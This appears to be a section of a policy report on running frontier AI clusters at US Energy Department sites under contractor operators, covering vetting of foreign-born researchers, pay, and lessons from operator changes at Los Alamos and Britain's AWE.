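- All 11 researchers whom Meta named when it launched its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

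These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because many researchers born abroad have since become citizens. None of the studies counts citizens at the frontier developers, so the share of researchers the rule would exclude there is unknown. A naturalized citizen can get a clearance, but investigators look closely at foreign relatives and travel, and such cases often take longer.

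Researchers from China have mostly stayed in the United States. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organizations and had papers at a leading AI conference in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the country and ten had returned to China, KrASIA reports. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) also saw signs that a growing number of talented Chinese researchers were choosing not to come. Half of the researchers presenting at the same conference in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Those shares cover presenters worldwide, the pool from which American companies recruit.

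Foreign nationals can do unclassified work at DOE sites if the site approves them after security, export control and counterintelligence reviews. People from countries that DOE considers sensitive face additional checks. The science laboratories, such as Oak Ridge and Argonne, have long hosted thousands of foreign researchers under these rules.

The weapons sites are much stricter. Since April 2025, federal law has barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of NNSA's laboratories and production plants, unless DOE grants a waiver. A cluster at Los Alamos would therefore exclude many more AI researchers than one at Oak Ridge, even if both did only unclassified work. DOE would have to weigh that against NNSA's greater experience handling secrets.

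### Pay, shares and motives

Los Alamos and Livermore advertise most jobs for experienced scientists at about $100,000 to $250,000 a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research staff, and also grant shares that can be worth far more. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Meta has offered the most sought-after people packages worth tens of millions of dollars.

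An operator could pay more than a federal agency, because its staff are not on the civil service pay scale. But federal law limits how much of any contractor employee's yearly pay the government will reimburse, and the limit for 2024 was $646,000. An agency can make exceptions for scientists and engineers with scarce skills. A developer acting as operator could also pay anything above the limit from its commercial revenue, unlike UT-Battelle, which has no other business.

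Contractor operation also has an advantage for researchers who own shares in an AI developer. Conflict-of-interest rules can force federal employees to sell shares in companies their work might affect. LawAI points out that contractors' staff generally don't face those rules, so a researcher could join a GOCO cluster and keep a stake in the developer. A laboratory that employed its researchers directly, as Schneier and Sanders propose, would have to ask many of them to sell shares that make up most of their wealth.

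Money may not determine whether the most valuable researchers would join or stay. Drawing on several years of technical work at a frontier developer, jhallard writes in the 2026 blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a surprising number of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that they care more about a company's mission, its prestige and how interesting the work is. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety. Such people might welcome a site that kept a dangerous model out of a rival state's hands, but some would refuse to work at one run by the nuclear weapons agency.

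### Vetting without a clearance

Gekker and colleagues suggest tailored checks for specific risks as an alternative to full clearances. Either way, they want several levels of access, with new checks whenever someone gains more control over sensitive information. Companies would need clear legal authority to run such a scheme, and the government would have to decide which companies it covered and how to enforce it.

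A tailored background check could cover a Canadian or Indian researcher as easily as an American one, if the site's rules allowed foreign nationals. It would work less well for someone who grew up in China, where American investigators can't interview neighbors or rely on official records. The Army had the same difficulty with Klaus Fuchs's early life in Germany.

Vetting also has to continue after someone is hired. About 984,000 contractor employees are now in a federal system that continuously checks records and raises alerts for events such as arrests. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors told officials there is no reliable deadline for resolving an alert, and that an open alert can keep a person from moving to a new project. Teams at AI companies change often, so a few unresolved alerts could hold up important work.

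Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict vetting can slow research, put off talented people, and leave only one person with access to an important system. jhallard expects classified work to divide a company's staff into groups that can't talk freely. The Manhattan Project lends some support to this objection. Groves had to allow open scientific meetings at Los Alamos, and frontier AI research is more like bomb design than the routine work of running equipment at Y-12.

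A citizens-only rule would also have excluded some of the project's best people. Enrico Fermi, who led the construction of the first reactor, was an Italian citizen and for much of 1942 was legally an enemy alien. In a 1940 report, Army intelligence had advised against employing him on secret work. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was born in Germany and had become an American citizen only in 1941.

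A citizenship rule would have kept out only one of the four known spies at Los Alamos, and it would also have kept out Fermi. The one spy was Fuchs, whom the Army admitted on another government's word, and supporters of strict vetting can point to his case. The other three, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, were born in the United States. The open meetings helped the spies more than the lack of a citizenship rule did.

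The draft SL5 standard already keeps researchers off the machines that hold the weights, which suggests a compromise. The government could reserve its deepest background investigations and its citizenship rule for the small group that administers those machines, and apply tailored checks to everyone else. This would protect the weights better than it would protect the research methods, which most of the staff would still need to discuss.

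### Changing the operator at Los Alamos

The threat of replacement is supposed to keep an operator careful, because the government can change contractors and keep the site and most of the staff. Los Alamos, which the University of California had run alone since 1943, has changed operators twice since 2006.

After repeated security and management failures, DOE announced in April 2003 that it would open the contract to competition. In December 2005 it chose Los Alamos National Security, a new company owned by the University of California, the engineering company Bechtel and two other contractors, over a team from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. The new company took over in June 2006.

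Most employees kept their jobs. They moved to the new company's payroll and could choose between a pension modeled on the university's plan and a package based on retirement savings. The laboratory had a new director and senior managers, but its scientists continued their work on the same weapons in the same buildings.

The change was expensive. In its last years as sole operator, the university could earn at most about $8.7 million a year, while the new company's fee was about $79 million, or 3.6 percent of the laboratory's $2.2 billion budget. The company also owed a state tax that the university, as a nonprofit, had not paid. In September 2007 the director warned that a $350 million budget shortfall might force him to lay off 2,500 people. The fee and the tax accounted for a large part of the shortfall. Several hundred people eventually left voluntarily.

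The higher fee did not reliably improve performance. Police found classified files in a trailer near Los Alamos within five months of the handover. In February 2014 a waste drum burst at DOE's underground repository in New Mexico because the laboratory had packed it with the wrong absorbent, and the repository closed for almost three years. NNSA cut the company's fee for that year by about 90 percent. In December 2015, after the company failed to earn another contract extension, NNSA decided to hold a new competition.

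The winner, a nonprofit called Triad National Security, took over in November 2018. Its members are Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and, once again, the University of California. Triad brought in a former director of Oak Ridge to lead the laboratory. Employees again kept most of their pay and benefits when they moved to the new operator.

Results since then have been mixed. In 2023 NNSA cited Triad for four nuclear safety events that had occurred in 2021. In October 2024 the agency accepted the laboratory's first plutonium core for a new warhead, the W87-1. These results are hard to attribute entirely to the operator, because the workforce, the old buildings and the federal supervisors stayed largely the same.

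Los Alamos shows that the government can change a laboratory's operator without losing its workforce, but the new operator may do no better. Each change there took about three years from the decision to put the contract out to bid. DOE moved faster at Brookhaven, where it dismissed the operator in May 1997 over a radioactive leak and had a replacement in place ten months later. AI data centers are growing so quickly that even ten months is a long time for a frontier cluster to have an operator that knows it is leaving.

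### Why Britain took its weapons establishment back

The United Kingdom eventually stopped using contractors to manage its nuclear weapons work. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains the warheads for British submarines, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. The government ran it directly until 1993, when it handed management to a private consortium but kept ownership of the sites. A second consortium took over in 2000. By the end, Lockheed Martin owned 51 percent of that consortium, and the engineering company Jacobs and the outsourcing company Serco owned 24.5 percent each.

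In November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would end the contract early and take ownership of AWE in July 2021. It did not blame the consortium, and said the existing arrangement had brought benefits. Its official reasons were that direct ownership would simplify its relationship with AWE, let it manage the nuclear deterrent with more agility, and give taxpayers better value by removing the commercial arrangements in between.

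The ministry also had recent evidence of trouble from the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. In January 2020, the office reported that a new warhead assembly plant at Burghfield was more than six years late and that its expected cost had risen from £734 million to £1.8 billion. The auditors partly blamed the ministry's contracts, which left the government with most of the risk and gave the contractor too little reason to control costs. They also found that builders had started work before the design was ready. Public ownership could remove the contract problem, but officials could still start building before a design was ready.

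AWE's staff worked for AWE plc, whose shares the consortium held. When the ministry took the shares, the staff kept the same employer.

| Change | From decision to handover | Who took over | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2006 | About three years | A company partly owned by the old operator | Moved to the new company with a choice of pension |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | Almost three years | A nonprofit that included one of the old partners | Moved again, with most benefits intact |
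| AWE, 2021 | Eight months | The Ministry of Defence | Stayed with the same company |

The British government could take AWE back because it had run the establishment for decades, and the people who understood the warheads stayed. The American government has never trained a frontier model, so if it took over from a developer, it would depend even more on the existing staff.

### Could the government replace a frontier developer?

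Weapons scientists tend to stay when the operator changes because they have few alternatives. Only a handful of American sites do similar work, and a designer at Los Alamos who dislikes the new company would probably have to move to California to find a comparable job. But an AI researcher in California can often change employers without moving, and the state doesn't enforce noncompete agreements.

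jhallard argues that a frontier developer's value lies largely in knowledge that its staff have never written down. There is no settled recipe for a leading model. Researchers choose settings partly by judgment, experiments succeed or fail for reasons that nobody fully understands, and each specialist knows a different part of the process. A government can seize chips, code and weights, but it can't force someone to stay or to work hard.

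The essay describes a scenario in which the government steadily forces its will on a developer. People first stop working late and start documenting decisions to protect themselves. Then three or four crucial researchers leave within a month, and their managers spend time reorganizing instead of improving the model. Customers and investors then leave too, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

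This thought experiment assumes a bitter fight. Researchers who joined a GOCO cluster knowing that the operator might change would have less reason to feel betrayed. But Meta's experience supports part of the argument. According to jhallard, the company hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at enormous cost and, as of early 2026, still had not caught up with the leaders. If well-chosen top researchers can't quickly become a leading team, a new operator that kept half of the old staff might get much less than half of the old team's output. The Cairo Review similarly argues that a nationalized Chinese developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers.

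A new operator would still have the chips, the weights, the training code, the data and the records of past experiments if the contract let the government keep them. If the new operator were another frontier developer, its researchers would understand most of this material. They could run the existing model from the first day and might learn useful methods from the code.

| What the old operator leaves | Would it still be there? | How useful would it be? |
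|---|---|---|
| Building, power and chips | Yes | Fully useful at once |
| Technicians, administrators and guards | Mostly, if they keep their pay and benefits | Fully useful at once |
| Weights and code | Only if the contract says so | Useful at once, but soon behind rivals |
| Records of experiments | Only if the contract says so | Harder to interpret without the people who ran them |
| Researchers | Perhaps a minority | Essential for the next model |

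jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter. That would be acceptable for a government that wanted to keep using a finished model, but not for one that wanted to train the next.

Automation could weaken the argument from staff knowledge. jhallard concedes this, noting that every frontier developer is trying to automate as much of its research as it can. A developer that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to take over, but if AI systems do most of the research and 15 executives supervise it, the government can replace the executives and keep the systems. Alternatively, AI may never be able to reproduce the judgment of the last 50 researchers, who would then keep their bargaining power indefinitely.

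If the automation of AI research goes far enough, the weights will contain much of the skill that staff now have. That would make it easier for the government to change operators, but a foreign state that stole the weights would also gain more, since it would get a research workforce along with a product. Developers would also fight harder for the right to take their weights with them if they were replaced.

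For now, the government could best preserve its power to change operators by hiring a neutral company to run the site, with developers as tenants. DOE could replace that company much as it replaced the operators of Los Alamos. If a developer broke the security rules, DOE could remove it and offer the chips to a rival.

Even that threat would be weaker than it is at a weapons laboratory. Universities and engineering companies compete to run Los Alamos, but jhallard counts only three or four organizations able to produce a leading model. Each has its own data centers and might not want a contract that DOE had just taken from a competitor.
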